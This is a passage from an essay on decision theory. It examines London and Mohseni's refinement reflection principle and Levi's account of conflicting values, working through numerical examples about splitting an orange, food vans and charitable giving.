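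Suppose splitting the orange is worth 5 to the arborist. On reflection, the arborist finds that the split is worth 8 if the baker takes the rind and 2 if the baker takes the fruit. If both versions were equally likely, agreeing to a split without reflecting would have yielded 5 on average. The arborist can now propose the version worth 8, a gain of 3.

The arborist cannot know beforehand that the numbers will be 8 and 2. London and Mohseni therefore give the agent probabilities for how its valuations might settle, and require that

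U₀(A) = E[(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂) / (p₁ + p₂)]

where U₀(A) is the act's present utility, u₁ and u₂ are the utilities the agent will give its two versions, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities it will give them. They call this the *refinement reflection principle*. In words, the agent's present valuation of an act should equal the valuation it expects to have after thinking. It is a close relative of the principle that Arntzenius defended for desires.

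Suppose the arborist's only alternative is to leave the orange alone, which is worth 4, and that reflection could go in three ways, with the two versions equally likely in each:

| Value of the two versions | Probability | Average of the versions | Best option after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 8 |
| 10 and 6 | 0.25 | 8 | 10 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 (leave the orange alone) |

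The averages have an expected value of 2.5 + 2 + 0.5 = 5, as the principle requires. The best options have an expected value of 4 + 2.5 + 1 = 7.5. The expected gain from reflection is therefore 2.5, although a quarter of the time the arborist ends up with an option worth less than splitting seemed to be worth before reflection.

Their Theorem 11 generalises this. If an agent satisfies the principle and is uncertain how its best act will divide, refining that act has strictly positive expected value. This holds because the better of two versions is worth more than a mixture of them unless the two are worth exactly the same, and the theorem's uncertainty condition gives such ties probability zero. Good's theorem does not guarantee a strict gain.

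The theorem assumes that the agent can choose between the versions. "Bet on the coin" also divides into "bet and win" and "bet and lose", but this doesn't help a bettor, who cannot choose to win. London and Mohseni allow for a limit on how finely an agent can control what it does. The theorem also assumes that the agent trusts its own reflection. Someone who expects a salesman to talk them into overvaluing a car does not satisfy this principle, and may do better not to think about the car while the salesman is there.

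Reflection also takes time. London and Mohseni prove that if each round of reflection carries a fixed penalty and brings a smaller expected gain than the last, the agent should stop when the next expected gain is less than the penalty. With expected gains of 3, 1.5 and 0.75 and a penalty of 1 per round, the agent should reflect twice, for an expected net gain of 2.5.

### Refinement between two people

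The baker can gain from the arborist's discovery too. Suppose the whole orange is worth 10 to each of them, but the arborist gets 8 of that from the fruit and the baker gets 8 from the rind. Cutting the orange in half gives them 5 each, but giving the fruit to the arborist and the rind to the baker gives them 8 each. London and Mohseni generalise this to Nash bargaining, a standard model in which two parties choose the division that maximises the product of their gains. They prove that both parties expect to do strictly better after refinement if there is some chance that they weigh the parts differently. The possible gains grow as their priorities diverge.

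They also argue that refinement can turn a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, into a positive-sum one. For example, a new food van wants to park near a popular one to poach its customers, while the popular van wants to avoid it. Each chooses between the market and the station. If they choose the same place, the newcomer gains 1 and the popular van loses 1. If they choose different places, the reverse happens. In equilibrium both choose at random, and each averages 0.

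The newcomer then notices that the market has two pitches. One is worth 0.2 more to it than it had thought the market was worth, and the other 0.2 less. The pitch that is better for the newcomer is equally likely to raise or lower the popular van's takings by 0.2. At the new equilibrium, the newcomer averages +0.1 and the popular van either +0.1 or −0.1. Both vans therefore gain in half of the cases, while in the rest their interests remain exactly opposed.

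London and Mohseni state a stronger theorem, that both players expect a strict gain at the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. But the popular van's expected gain here is zero, and it stays zero if the changes in payoff vary continuously and symmetrically around zero, as their set-up permits. Their proof finds no first-order gain for the second player at the equilibrium nearest the original one. It then relies on the players settling on the best of several equilibria, but the vans' game has only one. Refinement raises the total payoff on average in this game, but the player who refines gets all of the average gain. London and Mohseni also exclude games such as chess and poker, whose rules keep them zero-sum however finely the players divide their moves.

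### Conflicts with no fixed weights

Refinement is harder to apply when an agent is torn between two values and has no single number for each version. The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that agents often have to choose while torn in this way. *Uncertainty as a Source of Conflict*, a chapter of his book *Hard Choices* (1986), contrasts such conflict with simple ignorance. For example, a physician may believe that abortion is wrong except to save the mother from death or serious harm, but not know whether a particular mother is in danger. The physician's values do not conflict, because they give a clear answer in either case. The coin-flip agent is in the same position.

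When values conflict, Levi recommends suspending judgement between them, and he denies that this means giving each a probability. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, Levi (2006) first argues this for probability judgements. Suppose someone is undecided between two probability functions and gives each a probability of one half. Averaging them produces a third function, and the person is now committed to it, so they are no longer undecided. Levi concludes that probability judgements are neither true nor false, and extends the conclusion to value judgements.

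Levi holds that every weighted average of the conflicting utility functions is permissible, and that a rational agent may choose any option that scores highest on at least one of these averages. Suppose an agent has not settled how clips weigh against staples, and can make 100 clips, 100 staples, or 60 of each. With equal weights, 60 of each scores 60 and the others score 50. Each of the others scores highest when its item has most of the weight, so all three options are permissible. If the compromise yields only 40 of each, it scores 40 on every weighting, while at least one of the others always scores 50 or more. The agent must then choose 100 clips or 100 staples. But if the only options were 100 clips and 40 of each, both would be permissible, since 40 of each scores higher when clips have little weight. Many decision theorists regard this dependence on the other options as inconsistent,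 but Levi accepts it.

A small bonus to one option can distinguish an agent with leftover probabilities from one whose values are indeterminate. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, considers someone choosing between an arts charity, where a donation does 20 units of good for the arts, and a homelessness charity, where it relieves 25 units of suffering. The correct weight for the arts is between 0.4 and 0.6, with the remainder for relieving suffering, but nothing makes any weight in that range the right one. At 0.4 the arts charity loses by 8 to 15, and at 0.6 it wins by 12 to 10. Adding 1 to the arts charity's score changes these to 9 to 15 and 13 to 10, so the choice remains unsettled. An agent whose leftover probabilities average to a weight of 5/9 for the arts would rate the two charities equally, and the same bonus would make it choose the arts charity.

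London and Mohseni suggest that such an agent might not need weights if it looks for better versions of its options. Suppose lying to a friend scores 6 for compassion and 2 for honesty, while telling the truth scores 3 and 5. The agent might then distinguish telling the truth in public, which scores −1 and 4, from telling it gently in private, which scores 7 and 6. The private version beats lying on both values, so the weights no longer matter. They prove that refining options in this way will resolve a dilemma with positive probability, but only if the agent's beliefs already allow for such a version. The theorem doesn't establish how often people will find one.

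### Finding out or making up one's mind?

London and Mohseni present refinement as a counterpart to learning facts, in which agents treat their utility functions as "provisional hypotheses". But their formal model starts with an unbounded agent that has considered every distinction and has a complete utility function. They define the bounded agent's function as the part of the complete function that covers the propositions the bounded agent has considered, so the complete function contained the 8 and the 2 before the arborist thought about rind. The arborist discovers the values that function assigns, just as an agent that calculates a digit of pi discovers the values U assigns. This is consistent with the argument that no system can learn its final values.

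Taken strictly, though, the definition conflicts with the rest of their model. If the complete function already gives splitting the orange a value of 5, the values of its two versions must average 5, and reflection could never reveal values of 10 and 6. But London and Mohseni explicitly allow reflection to change both an act's value and its probability. We could remove the conflict by treating the bounded agent's numbers as estimates of the complete function's values, but then refinement looks even more like learning facts.

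Their extension still goes beyond Good's theorem. Good's agent starts with a list of acts and possible results, while the arborist has no thought about rind that it could assign a probability to. Bostrom's envelope agent has a similar problem if it has never thought of the right candidate. In both cases the agent lacks the concepts to state what it doesn't know, but there may still be a fact for it to find.

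Whether a selecting fact exists depends on how reflection works. If the arborist would reach 8 and 2 by any reasonable route, then "what I would conclude" is a selecting fact, and a meta-utility function can include it. If starting with cooking would lead to 8 and 2, but starting with planting would lead to 4 and 6, someone has to decide which route counts, just as designers have to choose between a programmer's answers to a plain question and a leading one. We cannot use Theorem 11 to determine which case holds, because it requires only probabilities for the possible results.

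Levi gives a reason to doubt that there is always an answer to find. In *Value Structures*, another chapter of *Hard Choices*, Jones believes in repaying debts and can repay Smith in cash or by cheque. This commitment ranks both above not paying, but it neither ranks one above the other nor makes them equal. Jones can distinguish these two ways of repaying without finding a hidden preference between them. In *Conflict and Inquiry* (1986), Levi follows the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that conflicts between commitments prompt people to revise those commitments.

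The refinement reflection principle is harder to justify if Jones has to decide what an option is worth to him rather than discover it. Someone who is about to discover what an option is worth should already value it at the average of what they might discover. It is less clear why someone who is about to decide what it is worth should average over the decisions they might make. Without the principle, the theorem no longer guarantees that reflection is worth anything in advance.
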